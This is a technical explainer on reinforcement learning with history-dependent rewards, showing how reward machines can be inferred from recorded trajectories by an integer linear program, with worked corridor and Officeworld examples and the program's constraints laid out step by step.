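# Inferring reward machines from observed trajectories by integer linear programming

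## Rewards that depend on history, and the machines that represent them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Most of its algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Many ordinary tasks break that assumption. For example, a delivery robot should receive a reward at the office door only if it picked something up earlier, but its state at the door may not show whether it did. A reward machine is a small automaton that supplies the missing memory by changing state when relevant events occur, and it emits a reward at every step. People have usually written reward machines by hand. Hyde and Santos (2024) showed in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* how to infer one from recorded states, actions and rewards by solving an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a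 linear objective, linear constraints and whole-number variables.

### Markov rewards and a task that lacks one

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a probability distribution ρ over starting states. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the past only through the current state and action. A Markov reward R(s, a, s′) depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

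Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, with a coffee machine in the left cell, a hall in the middle and an office on the right. The state is the agent's current cell. The agent starts in the hall and moves left or right at each step, staying where it is if it moves into an end wall. It picks up coffee by entering the left cell. If it reaches the office after picking up coffee, it earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Every other step earns 0.

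A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected discounted return, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … in which later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the best plan in the corridor is to go left, right, right, which gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81.

The plan requires the agent to go left on its first visit to the hall and right on its second, so no policy that always takes the same action in the same cell can carry it out. An agent that always goes left from the hall shuttles between the hall and the coffee machine, and one that always goes right arrives at the office without coffee. Similarly, the step from hall to office earns 0 before the agent has fetched coffee and 1 afterwards. A reward like this, which depends on earlier events in the trajectory (the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards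 from one episode) as well as on the current step, is called a non-Markov reward.

### What happens to Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard algorithm for finding a policy when the agent does not know T or R in advance. It keeps a table with an entry q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards a target:

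q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. In a Markov decision process the entries converge to the true optimal values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

The entry for going right from the hall is an estimate of the move's average reward, which depends on how often the agent makes the move. Suppose the agent goes right with probability x each time it is in the hall. Before it first goes left for coffee, it makes an average of x/(1 − x) trips to the office, all of which earn nothing. After fetching coffee it makes exactly one more, which earns 1. The average reward for the move is therefore 1/(1 + x/(1 − x)), which simplifies to 1 − x, so it falls as the agent goes right more often. Updates to the table change x, and so change the quantity that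 Q-learning is trying to estimate. Hyde and Santos make the general point that "expectations have no stable solution" unless transitions and rewards are Markov.

In the corridor, the table has a single row for the hall, so a trip to the coffee machine looks like a two-step detour back to the same place. Once the entries settle, the one for left is 0.81 times the one for right. An agent that follows its table but takes a random action one time in ten will then go right with probability 0.95, for an average reward of 0.05, and the entries settle at about 0.22 for right and 0.18 for left. A policy read off this table walks to the office without coffee and earns nothing. If the agent stops exploring but keeps updating, the entries never settle. Trips to the office without coffee lower the entry for right until left looks better. The agent then passes the coffee machine and eventually collects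 its reward, which raises the entry for right, and the cycle repeats.

Q-learning can converge in some non-Markov environments, so "no stable solution" is too strong as a universal statement. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves that it converges when the agent follows a fixed randomised policy whose long-run averages exist. The limit solves the usual equations with averaged rewards and transitions in place of the true ones, which in the corridor amounts to holding x still. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example of a non-Markov reward process on which Q-learning reaches the optimal values. An older survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, judged that the algorithm handles small violations of the Markov requirement well, but that some simple environments make it oscillate. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov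 Processes* (2026) finds that convergence may still fail when the agent approximates its table with a linear function, because exploring and exploiting can visit states with different long-run frequencies. The corridor shows that convergence is not enough, since the limit can be an average of two situations that call for opposite actions.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward over the given states can express. This holds whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. In a grid whose states are positions, for example, no Markov reward makes the four policies "always go left", "always go up", "always go right" and "always go down" strictly better than every other policy. The problem is worse in the corridor, where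 no fixed choice of action in each cell delivers coffee, whatever the reward.

### The reward machine

The general model for such tasks is the non-Markov reward decision process. It keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and starting distribution of a Markov decision process, but its reward function depends on the whole history of states and actions. Treating each complete history as a state would turn it back into a Markov decision process, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, and a learner would rarely see the same one twice. The coffee task needs only one bit of that history, namely whether the agent has fetched coffee.

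A reward machine stores the part of history that matters. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea, and later papers have adjusted the details. In the form that Hyde and Santos use, the machine has:

- a finite set U of machine states, one of which, u₁, is the initial state;
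- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode;
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events of the latest step;
- a reward function δᵣ, which gives the number that the machine emits on that transition.

The events come from a set P of propositions, statements such as "the agent is at the coffee machine" that are true or false at each step. A labelling function L maps each environment transition (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions that the transition makes true. In the corridor, any move into the coffee cell is labelled "coffee", any move into the office is labelled "office", and any move into the hall has an empty label.

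The machine for the coffee task has two states, not counting the terminal one:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ (no coffee yet) | office, or none | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂ (has coffee) | office | end | 1 |
| u₂ (has coffee) | coffee, or none | u₂ | 0 |

Suppose the agent first tries the office, finds no reward there, and then goes back for coffee:

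| Step | Environment transition | Event | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall, right, office | office | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | office, left, hall | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | hall, left, coffee cell | coffee | u₁ → u₂ | 0 |
| 4 | coffee cell, right, hall | none | u₂ → u₂ | 0 |
| 5 | hall, right, office | office | u₂ → end | 1 |

Steps 1 and 5 are the same environment transition, but their rewards differ because the machine is in a different state at each step. The state changed at step 3, the only step that moved the machine from u₁ to u₂.

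Pairing the environment state with the machine state restores the Markov property. When the agent takes action a in the pair (s, u), the environment moves to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), which depends only on s and a. The labelling function maps (s, a, s′) to a set of events. The function δᵤ maps u and those events to the machine's next state u′, and u, the events and u′ determine the reward. None of these steps depends on anything before (s, u), so the pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process, called the abstract product, and Q-learning's guarantee applies again.

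In the corridor example, the table's single row for the hall becomes two, one for each machine state. In u₁, going left has value 0.81 and going right has value 0.66, because the trip to the office and back wastes two steps. In u₂, going right has value 1 and going left has value 0.81. The best action now differs between the rows, as the task requires. The table grows by a factor equal to the number of machine states. The argument assumes that the environment's own transitions are Markov in s. If the corridor had a hidden door that opened and shut, a reward machine for the coffee task would not make it Markov.

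Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Machines* that a machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions describe, which are built from sequence, choice and repetition. It therefore cannot base rewards on how many times the agent has visited a cell, with no upper limit on the count. It can count up to a fixed ceiling, but it needs an extra state for each number.

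### Officeworld

Much of the research on reward machines uses a larger version of the corridor, a grid of connected rooms called Officeworld. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced it in 2018, along with reward machines themselves. The agent moves one square at a time in any of the four compass directions. The map contains coffee machines, a mail room, an office, four marked locations named A, B, C and D, and decorations that the agent breaks by stepping on them. The eight propositions are coffee, mail, office, decoration, and one for each marked location. Hyde and Santos use four tasks on this map.

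| Task | When the agent earns the reward | Machine states | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | on reaching the office with coffee | 2 | whether it has coffee |
| Mail | on reaching the office with the mail | 2 | whether it has the mail |
| Coffee and mail | on reaching the office with both, fetched in either order | 4 | neither, coffee only, mail only, or both |
| Patrol | on completing visits to A, B, C and D in that order | 4 | how far the patrol has got |

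These counts leave out terminal states, from which nothing further can happen, so other drawings of the same tasks can show more states. The coffee machine in the 2018 paper has four states because it includes terminal states for "broke a decoration" and "delivered". Toro Icarte and colleagues added terminal states to the definition later. In Hyde and Santos's version, entering a square with a decoration ends the episode with a reward of −1. That penalty depends only on the square the agent enters, so it is a Markov reward and needs no memory.

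### Machines that emit numbers and automata that answer yes or no

Reward machines are similar to deterministic finite automata, which are much older. A deterministic finite automaton also has states, an initial state and a transition function, but it has a set of accepting states in place of rewards. It accepts a sequence of inputs if reading the sequence leaves it in an accepting state, and rejects the sequence otherwise.

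In *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe a care robot that should make sure its patient takes a daily medicine, but only after lunch. Their automaton has a starting state, a state for "has had lunch" and an accepting state that it reaches when the patient then takes the medicine. The designer assigns a reward of 100 to acceptance separately, since the automaton itself contains no rewards. If the robot has several duties, each gets its own automaton and reward, and the total reward is the sum over the automata that accept.

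A reward machine assigns a numerical reward to each transition. Suppose the office task gave a reward of 1 for coffee alone and 2 for coffee with the mail. That would take two yes-or-no automata, but one reward machine with four states could emit either amount. Hyde and Santos describe automata as inherently less expressive for this reason, which is true of a single automaton. But a collection of automata running in parallel, with their rewards added together, is itself a reward machine whose states are combinations of the automata's states, so the collection is no less expressive.

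The difference matters more when someone has to infer the machine from data. A learner that builds a separate automaton for each reward value looks for patterns only in states and actions, while one that builds a single reward machine can also use rewards as evidence about the past. For example, a small reward early in an episode may reveal which path the agent took and so help explain a reward at the end.

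### From temporal logic to reward machines

The coffee example goes back to 1996, when, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. They defined the non-Markov reward decision process and observed that dynamic programming, the basis of the standard solution methods, does not apply directly to such processes. One could add variables to the state by hand to track requests, but they thought it took considerable cleverness to do this without making the state space needlessly large.

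They instead wrote the reward in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, with operators such as "previously", "at some time in the past" and "since". A designer could assign a reward value to the formula "coffee has arrived now, and there was a request at some time in the past". An algorithm then worked out which facts about the past were needed to evaluate each formula and added them to the states. This can increase the number of states. In one of their examples, with two propositions and a reward that depends on what was true two steps earlier, four states become twelve. A reward that depends on what was true n steps earlier can require 2ⁿ different labels for a single state.

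Later work changed the logic and used automata to track history. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) offered a more expressive language and a way to construct the smallest equivalent Markov decision process. Camacho and colleagues translated each formula into a finite automaton and ran the automata alongside the environment. In the worst case, the size of the result is doubly exponential in the length of the formulas.

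Toro Icarte and colleagues approached the problem from reinforcement learning, where designers usually hide the reward function from the agent. They pointed out that someone has to program the reward anyway, so the agent might as well see the program. In a reward machine, the designer writes the automaton directly, and the agent can exploit its structure. For example, an agent that reaches the office without coffee can still work out what it would have earned there with coffee, so it can learn the second half of the task before it has completed the first. Their 2018 algorithm does this for every machine state after every step, and it converges to an optimal policy when the agent stores its estimates in a table.

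All of this assumes a designer who knows the task well enough to write the machine down, a requirement that researchers soon began to relax. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, combined the Q-learning and R-max algorithms with methods for learning automata from experience. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), the agent runs experiments, trying sequences of observations and recording the rewards that follow, until it can form a hypothesis about the machine. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, searched for a machine that fits recorded experience, but the user still had to supply detectors for the relevant events, such as one for "coffee", which gave the learner a large hint about what to remember.

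Hyde and Santos remove the propositions and the labelling function as well. Their learner starts with trajectories such as the five steps in the corridor, without the columns for events and machine states. In that record, the move from hall to office earned 0 once and 1 another time. The learner has to recover the machine from the record alone, with no prior information that coffee matters or that the task has two stages.

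## Reward conflicts and the abstract product

The input to the inference problem is a finite set of finite trajectories, where each step records a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. The output is a reward machine that makes the recorded rewards Markov, meaning that s, a, s′ and the machine's state at each step together determine r. A machine that reproduces all the recorded rewards is called consistent.

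Many machines can be consistent with the same data, so Hyde and Santos look for the smallest. They first minimise the number of machine states and then, among machines of that size, the number of transitions between different states. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, had posed a similar problem for a learner that already has event labels, but minimised only the number of states. They describe the preference for small machines as a form of Occam's razor, and their proof that the agent's policy becomes optimal in the limit relies on this preference.

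Hyde and Santos assume that some reward machine generates the true rewards, so the same history always produces the same reward. They also assume that states and actions are discrete, which makes it possible to tell when two recorded steps are the same.

### Reward conflicts

A reward conflict is a pair of records with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. The two records can come from one trajectory or from two. Suppose the data consist of the five-step trajectory from the corridor and a shorter one, in which the agent visits the office twice without ever fetching coffee:

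| Step | Five-step trajectory | Reward | Three-step trajectory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall, right, office | 0 | hall, right, office | 0 |
| 2 | office, left, hall | 0 | office, left, hall | 0 |
| 3 | hall, left, coffee cell | 0 | hall, right, office | 0 |
| 4 | coffee cell, right, hall | 0 | | |
| 5 | hall, right, office | 1 | | |

The move from hall to office appears four times. Its reward was 1 at the end of the five-step trajectory and 0 the other three times, so there are three conflicts.

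A conflict rules out every machine with a single state, so the learner needs memory. A single-state machine's reward depends only on the events of the current step, and those events depend only on s, a and s′, so the machine can't give two different rewards for the same transition. This reasoning assumes that rewards contain no noise and that s describes the environment completely. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) point out in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that a hidden environment state can also cause the same observation and action to produce different rewards.

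Conflicts also give a lower limit on the size of the machine. A given move from a given machine state always earns the same reward, so if one move earns three different rewards in the data, the machine must have at least three states. This limit can be far below the number of states needed. In the patrol task, completing the round earns 1 and arriving at the same spot too early earns 0, which implies at least two states, but the machine needs four.

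The absence of conflicts shows only that a Markov reward fits the recorded data. If every recorded trajectory in the corridor went left, right, right, the move from hall to office would always have earned 1. A one-state machine would fit this data perfectly, but an agent that used it would go straight to the office without coffee. Hyde and Santos encountered this problem in Officeworld, where the shortest route to the office crosses a coffee square, so their agent could perform the coffee task optimally without memory and without encountering a conflict. They had it act randomly 20% of the time instead of 10% until the first conflict appeared.

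### The four properties of the abstract product

To resolve a conflict, the learner assigns a machine state to the beginning and end of every recorded step. Two records that looked identical can then count as different transitions in the abstract product. Hyde and Santos call this product the abstract reward Markov decision process (ARMDP). For simplicity, they leave out terminal states, so in the coffee task the machine stays in u₂ when the agent delivers the coffee.

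The states of the abstract product are all the pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. The corridor has three cells and the coffee reward machine has two states, so there are six pairs. The agent can never occupy one of them, the coffee cell with u₁, because entering that cell moves the machine to u₂.

Second, every episode starts in machine state u₁. In the corridor, the starting pair is always (hall, u₁). Without this requirement, the learner could explain conflicts by giving trajectories different starting states. Suppose one agent goes straight to the office and earns 0, while another fetches coffee first and earns 1. If the machine started in u₁ for one and u₂ for the other, it could fit both trajectories without ever changing state. But an agent in the hall at the start of a new episode could not know which state applied. With a single starting state, the machine's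 current state depends only on what has happened during the episode.

The third property concerns transitions:

T̃((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = T(s, a, s′) if δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) = u′, and 0 otherwise.

The environment moves with its usual probabilities, and the machine adds no randomness. Going left from (hall, u₁) leads to (coffee cell, u₂) with probability 1. If the floor were slippery, the agent might reach (coffee cell, u₂) with probability 0.9 and remain at (hall, u₁) with probability 0.1. In both cases, an agent that knows the machine can work out the new machine state from the transition it has just made. Gaon and Brafman observed the same of their automata, whose state the agent cannot observe directly but can track.

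Finally, the reward function of the product is that of the machine:

R̃((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′), u′).

Going right from (hall, u₁) to (office, u₁) earns 0, and going right from (hall, u₂) to (office, u₂) earns 1. The conflict disappears because these are now two different transitions, each with a single reward.

If the machine is the true one, solving the product solves the original task, because any policy for the product earns the same expected discounted return in both, as Toro Icarte and colleagues observed. For an inferred machine, Hyde and Santos prove only that the sum of the rewards in each recorded trajectory, weighted by transition probabilities, is the same in the product as in the original process. Their proof uses only the fact that each step receives exactly one pair of machine states, so the equality would hold even for an assignment that resolved no conflicts,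 and it is not evidence that the machine is correct. The value of the product for unrecorded trajectories depends on a condition that Hyde and Santos add, that the recorded trajectories are representative.

### Hidden triggers in place of named events

The definition of the product includes the labelling function L, which Hyde and Santos's learner does not receive. Choosing the propositions for such a function is a large part of the problem. In *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior*, Christoffersen, Li and colleagues (2023) define a proposition as any statement about the history that is either true or false. A designer of Officeworld has to choose eight propositions from a set whose size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the episode.

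Hyde and Santos's learner instead treats every observed transition (s, a, s′) as a separate event and assigns the machine's next state for each machine state in which that transition occurs. Usually the machine stays in the same state. An observed transition that moves it to a different state is a hidden trigger. In the coffee task, the move from the hall into the coffee cell is a hidden trigger when the machine is in u₁.

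The learner has to find the triggers by elimination. In the five-step trajectory, the machine is in u₁ at step 1 and must be in another state by the start of step 5, since the same move earned a different reward. Any of the first four steps could have caused the change. The three-step trajectory rules out steps 1 and 2 as the sole trigger, because the agent made both moves and still earned nothing on its next trip to the office. The remaining candidates are entering the coffee cell and leaving it for the hall. No further data from the corridor could separate these two, since an agent that has entered the coffee cell must leave it to reach the office. Xu and colleagues note that several machines can encode the same reward function if they differ only on event sequences that the environment never permits.

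A hidden trigger identifies a place or a move but not what is there. The event "coffee" covers every coffee machine on a map, whereas a learner that works with raw transitions has to discover each one separately and will have no trigger for one the agent has never used. It also has to learn a separate trigger for each direction from which the agent can enter a coffee machine's square. Hyde and Santos avoid that repetition in their experiments by letting events depend only on the state the agent enters, but the triggers are still tied to particular squares. If someone moved the coffee machine to another room, a reward machine that reads "coffee" would still be correct once its labelling function was up to date, but the inferred machine would continue to change state at the old location.

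This also makes the result harder to understand, because the arrows of an inferred machine are labelled with grid squares and a reader needs the map to interpret them. Hyde and Santos argue that a reward machine for the coffee task conveys the need to bring coffee to the office without describing any states or actions, which is true when the arrows are labelled "coffee" and "office".

A learner can recover some of this structure by grouping places that play the same role. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that infers a labelling function together with the machine. The data contain no rewards, only states and the probability that an expert chooses each action after each history. In one experiment, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid travels back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous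 cells. The method used four labels, one each for the pick-up point, the drop-off point, the dangerous cells and everything else. The labels were anonymous symbols, and the method returned 12 solutions that differed only in their naming. A person would still have to name the label for "danger", but only once for all four cells.

Others had done without predefined propositions before Hyde and Santos. Gaon and Brafman's automata read environment states directly, and Christoffersen and colleagues learned automata from raw states and actions. Both used automata that accept or reject a history. One result from Christoffersen and colleagues suggests that consistency is stricter than an agent needs. In a ten-cell hallway where the agent had to visit the right end and then the left, one learned automaton misclassified some histories but still tracked enough information to support the best policy.

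### When a consistent machine exists

A consistent machine exists unless two identical histories have different rewards, where a history is the sequence of states and actions up to and including the current step.

To see why this condition is sufficient, arrange the trajectories in a prefix tree, which merges their shared beginnings. The root stands for the start of an episode, and each recorded step leads from one node to the next. The two corridor trajectories share their first two steps and then separate, so their tree has seven nodes:

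| From node | Environment transition | To node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | hall, right, office | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | office, left, hall | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | hall, right, office | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | hall, left, coffee cell | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | coffee cell, right, hall | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | hall, right, office | 7 | 1 |

This table is already a reward machine if each node counts as a machine state. The move from hall to office appears three times with different rewards, but these don't conflict because each move starts from a different node. The same construction works for any set of trajectories in which every branch of the tree has a single reward. A branch has two rewards only when two trajectories match in every state and action up to that point but differ in the reward.

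The condition is also necessary. A reward machine is deterministic and always starts in u₁, so identical histories take it through identical states and produce identical rewards. If the data contain identical histories with different rewards, which noise can cause, no reward machine of any size can fit them. Letting the machine take earlier rewards as input would not help, because all the rewards before the first step where the rewards differ are the same.

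Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016) make a similar assumption for Moore machines in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, requiring that the training data never pair one input sequence with two different outputs. For trajectories, the check has to cover every shared beginning as well as whole episodes, because two trajectories might match for ten steps except in the tenth reward and then diverge. A program can test for this while it builds the tree, before it searches for a small machine.

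The test shows whether Hyde and Santos's search can succeed. The search starts with two machine states and adds one whenever it finds no solution, a strategy known as deepening. It will never succeed if the data fail the test, but if they pass, an exact search will succeed by the time the number of machine states reaches the number of nodes, which is at most one more than the number of recorded steps. The same is true of the restricted search in their experiments, where the machine may not return to a state it has left, because a path through a tree never returns to an earlier node.

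The tree machine only memorises the data. It has no transition for an agent that starts by going left, because neither recorded agent did. Giantamidis and Tripakis tried completing such trees by keeping the automaton in its current state whenever it had no transition for an input, and found that the results generally predicted new sequences poorly. The two-state coffee machine fits the same eight recorded steps and also correctly predicts a reward of 1 for an agent that goes left, right, right.

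## The integer linear program, constraint by constraint

Hyde and Santos treat the search for the smaller machine as a labelling problem. Every recorded step needs two labels, for the machine's state before and after the step. A full set of labels determines a machine, because it shows where the machine went on each transition and what reward it emitted. Most sets contradict themselves, for example by sending the machine from one state to two different places on the same transition. The constraints of the integer linear program exclude these sets, and its objective selects one of the remaining sets with the fewest hidden triggers.

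The corridor provides an example small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the learner has recorded two trajectories. In one the agent fetches coffee and delivers it, and in the other it goes straight to the office:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | hall → coffee, reward 0 | coffee → hall, reward 0 | hall → office, reward 1 |
| Trajectory 2 | hall → office, reward 0 | | |

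The move from hall to office earned a reward of 1 in trajectory 1 and 0 in trajectory 2. This reward conflict means the machine needs at least two states. In these trajectories, a move's start and end cells determine the action, so we can omit the action from the notation.

### Edges and paths

Let K be the number of machine states. The program's main variables are binary:

O(m, n, i, j) = 1 if the machine goes from uᵢ to uⱼ at step n of trajectory m, and 0 otherwise.

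The pair (i, j) is an edge of the machine, and an edge may start and end in the same state. For instance, O(1, 2, 2, 2) = 1 means the machine is in u₂ both before and after the agent leaves the coffee cell in trajectory 1. Each step has K² possible edges, so the example, with K = 2 and four recorded steps, has 16 edge variables, which can be set in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways.

Hyde and Santos describe O as an array of size M × N × K × K, where M is the number of trajectories and N is the length of the longest. In the example, that gives 24 entries. Eight of them are for steps 2 and 3 of trajectory 2, which don't exist, so no constraint uses them. In their experiments, Hyde and Santos also leave out every variable with j < i, which prevents the machine from returning to a state it has left.

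The program gives each step exactly one edge:

Σᵢ Σⱼ O(m, n, i, j) = 1 for every trajectory m and every step n in it.

Since the variables are binary, a total of 1 means one of them is 1 and the others are 0. Each of the four steps in the example now has four options, which leaves 4⁴ = 256 settings.

Every trajectory must also start in u₁:

Σⱼ O(m, 1, 1, j) = 1 for every trajectory m.

The sum covers the edges that leave u₁ at step 1, so the first step has to use one of them. This constraint expresses the abstract product's requirement that the machine start in a single state, and it reduces the example to 64 settings.

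The appendix has the correct version of this constraint to implement; the paper's main text mistakenly sums over i instead of j. The misprinted version adds K copies of the same variable and requires a total of 1, which is impossible with two or more machine states.

Consecutive steps must also join up. The state in which the machine ends one step has to be the state in which it begins the next:

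Σᵢ O(m, n, i, j) = Σᵢ O(m, n + 1, j, i) for every trajectory m, every step n except the last, and every machine state j.

The left side is 1 if step n ends in uⱼ, and the right side is 1 if step n + 1 begins there. The index j is in last place on the left and second to last on the right because it is the end of one edge and the start of the next. For the first two steps of trajectory 1 and machine state u₂, the equation is

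O(1, 1, 1, 2) + O(1, 1, 2, 2) = O(1, 2, 2, 1) + O(1, 2, 2, 2).

If the machine enters u₂ as the agent reaches the coffee cell, the left side is 1, so its next transition must start from u₂. Without this constraint, the machine could finish step 2 in u₁ and begin step 3 in u₂, changing state without an event.

Each trajectory is now a connected path through the machine, starting in u₁. The machine's state after each of the four steps is still free, so 2⁴ = 16 settings remain.

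### One successor and one reward

None of the constraints so far compares one trajectory with another, or one visit to a place with a later visit. They would allow the same move from the same machine state to have different results each time. A reward machine is deterministic, so the program needs to know which edges each observed transition uses anywhere in the data. It keeps track of this with indicator variables:

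I(s, a, s′, i, j) = [ Σ O(m, n, i, j) ≥ 1 ]

where the sum runs over all the recorded steps whose transition is (s, a, s′). The square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. The indicator is therefore 1 if at least one record of the transition uses the edge from uᵢ to uⱼ, no matter how many do.

The program then allows at most one successor for each machine state and observed transition:

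Σⱼ I(s, a, s′, i, j) ≤ 1 for every observed transition (s, a, s′) and every machine state i.

Whenever the machine is in u₁ and the agent makes a given move, the machine must go to the same next state u₂. This makes δᵤ a function, as the abstract product requires. The constraint allows at most one next state, rather than exactly one, because the data may contain no record of a move in some machine state. Hyde and Santos note that the constraint would be an equality if it covered every possible transition.

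In the example, only the move from hall to office appears more than once. Suppose the machine is in u₁ at the start of step 3 of trajectory 1. It is also in u₁ at the start of trajectory 2, and the agent makes the same move, so both steps must end in the same machine state. This excludes four settings in which they end in different states, leaving 12.

A second family of indicators also takes account of the reward:

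I(s, a, r, s′, i, j) = [ Σ O(m, n, i, j) ≥ 1 ]

where the sum runs over the records of (s, a, s′) that earned r. The program allows each edge only one reward for each observed transition:

Σᵣ I(s, a, r, s′, i, j) ≤ 1 for every observed transition (s, a, s′) and all machine states i and j.

Here r ranges over the rewards that the data contain for that transition. (The paper writes rₙ for the reward of step n when it defines this set, but rₙ₊₁ elsewhere.) The constraint can exclude settings only if the transition has earned different rewards, because otherwise the sum has a single term. In the example, it excludes the four remaining settings in which step 3 of trajectory 1 starts in u₁, since that edge would have to emit both 1 and 0.

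| Constraints in force | Settings left |
|---|---|
| none | 65,536 |
| one edge per step | 256 |
| also start in u₁ | 64 |
| also continuity | 16 |
| also one successor | 12 |
| also one reward | 8 |

The reward constraint would be much weaker without the successor constraint. The machine could then stay in u₁ when the move from hall to office earned 0 and go from u₁ to u₂ when it earned 1. Each edge would have a single reward, but nothing would determine which edge the machine took, so it couldn't predict the reward. The successor constraint allows each machine state only one successor for a given move. Two records of the move that start in the same machine state must then share an edge, and therefore a reward, so records with different rewards must start in different machine states.

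Hyde and Santos say that because of the reward constraint, "rewards serve as memory" when earlier rewards are related to later ones. This helps the learner, because an early conflict narrows down where the triggers can be and makes later conflicts easier to explain. The machine's next state still depends only on its current state and the transition, not on the rewards.

### Writing "at least one" as linear inequalities

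The indicator definitions are the only part of the program that is not yet linear. An indicator goes from 0 to 1 when one record uses its edge and stays at 1 when a second record does. No linear formula can reproduce this behavior, but a few linear inequalities can enforce it.

Bhatia, in *Tips and tricks*, a tutorial for the optimisation language JuMP, gives the standard method for two binary variables. To make x₃ equal to "x₁ or x₂", the program requires x₁ ≤ x₃, x₂ ≤ x₃ and x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂. The move from hall to office has two records, so its indicator for staying in u₁, written I for short, satisfies:

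- I ≥ O(1, 3, 1, 1)
- I ≥ O(2, 1, 1, 1)
- I ≤ O(1, 3, 1, 1) + O(2, 1, 1, 1)

A lower limit forces I to be 1 if either record uses the edge, and the upper limit forces it to be 0 if neither does. Each additional record for a transition adds one lower limit and one term to the sum in the upper limit.

Hyde and Santos solve the program with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that accepts conditions of this kind directly. Gurobi's *GRBaddgenconstrOr* describes a constraint that sets a binary variable to 1 if and only if at least one variable in a list is 1. According to Gurobi's *General Constraints*, a user can always write such a constraint by hand with linear constraints, special ordered sets (which limit how many variables in a list can be non-zero) and possibly extra variables.

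The upper limit on I is not strictly necessary. The successor and reward constraints only restrict how many indicators can be 1, and the objective minimises a sum of indicators, so setting an indicator to 1 unnecessarily never helps. At worst, an indicator that affects neither the constraints nor the cost could take the wrong value, which would be harmless because the learner reads the machine from the edge variables. For the same reason, a programmer could let the indicators take any value between 0 and 1 and require whole numbers only for the edge variables.

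A single inequality can also replace the separate lower limits. If a transition has c records, c · I ≥ Σ O(m, n, i, j) forces the indicator to be 1 whenever any of those records uses the edge. Modellers call this a big-M constraint, with c as M. Bhatia warns that too small an M may give suboptimal solutions and too large an M may cause numerical difficulties for the solver. Here c is the right size, since the sum cannot exceed the number of records. The combined inequality saves a few lines but can give a weaker lower bound on the cost. Integer programming solvers usually get a quick first bound by allowing fractions. If one of two records uses an edge, the combined inequality then allows the indicator to be ½, whereas the separate inequalities require it to be 1.

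The complete program for the example is still small, with 16 edge variables, 12 transition indicators and 16 reward indicators. Each of the three distinct moves has four transition indicators. The reward indicators also come in sets of four, and the move from hall to office needs two sets because it has two rewards. In general, the program has K² edge variables for every recorded step, K² transition indicators for every distinct transition, and K² reward indicators for every distinct combination of transition and reward.

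### Choosing the number of machine states

The learner has to fix K before it can set up the variables, so Hyde and Santos's deepening search builds a new program for each value from K = 2 upwards and stops at the smallest K for which the solver finds a solution. Every larger K also has a solution, because the additional states can go unused.

Suppose the office pays only after two trips to the coffee machine, and the learner has these three trajectories:

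| Trajectory | Final reward |
|---|---|
| hall → office | 0 |
| hall → coffee → hall → office | 0 |
| hall → coffee → hall → coffee → hall → office | 1 |

All the other rewards are 0. The program has no solution with K = 2, even though the final move has only two different rewards. The shortest trajectory makes that move from u₁ and earns 0, so with two states the longest trajectory, which earns 1, must make it from u₂. The middle trajectory earns 0, so it must make the move from u₁. One trip to the coffee machine therefore takes the reward machine from u₁ back to u₁. A second trip repeats the same moves from the same state, so it also ends in u₁, but the reward machine must be in u₂ by then for the longest trajectory to earn 1.

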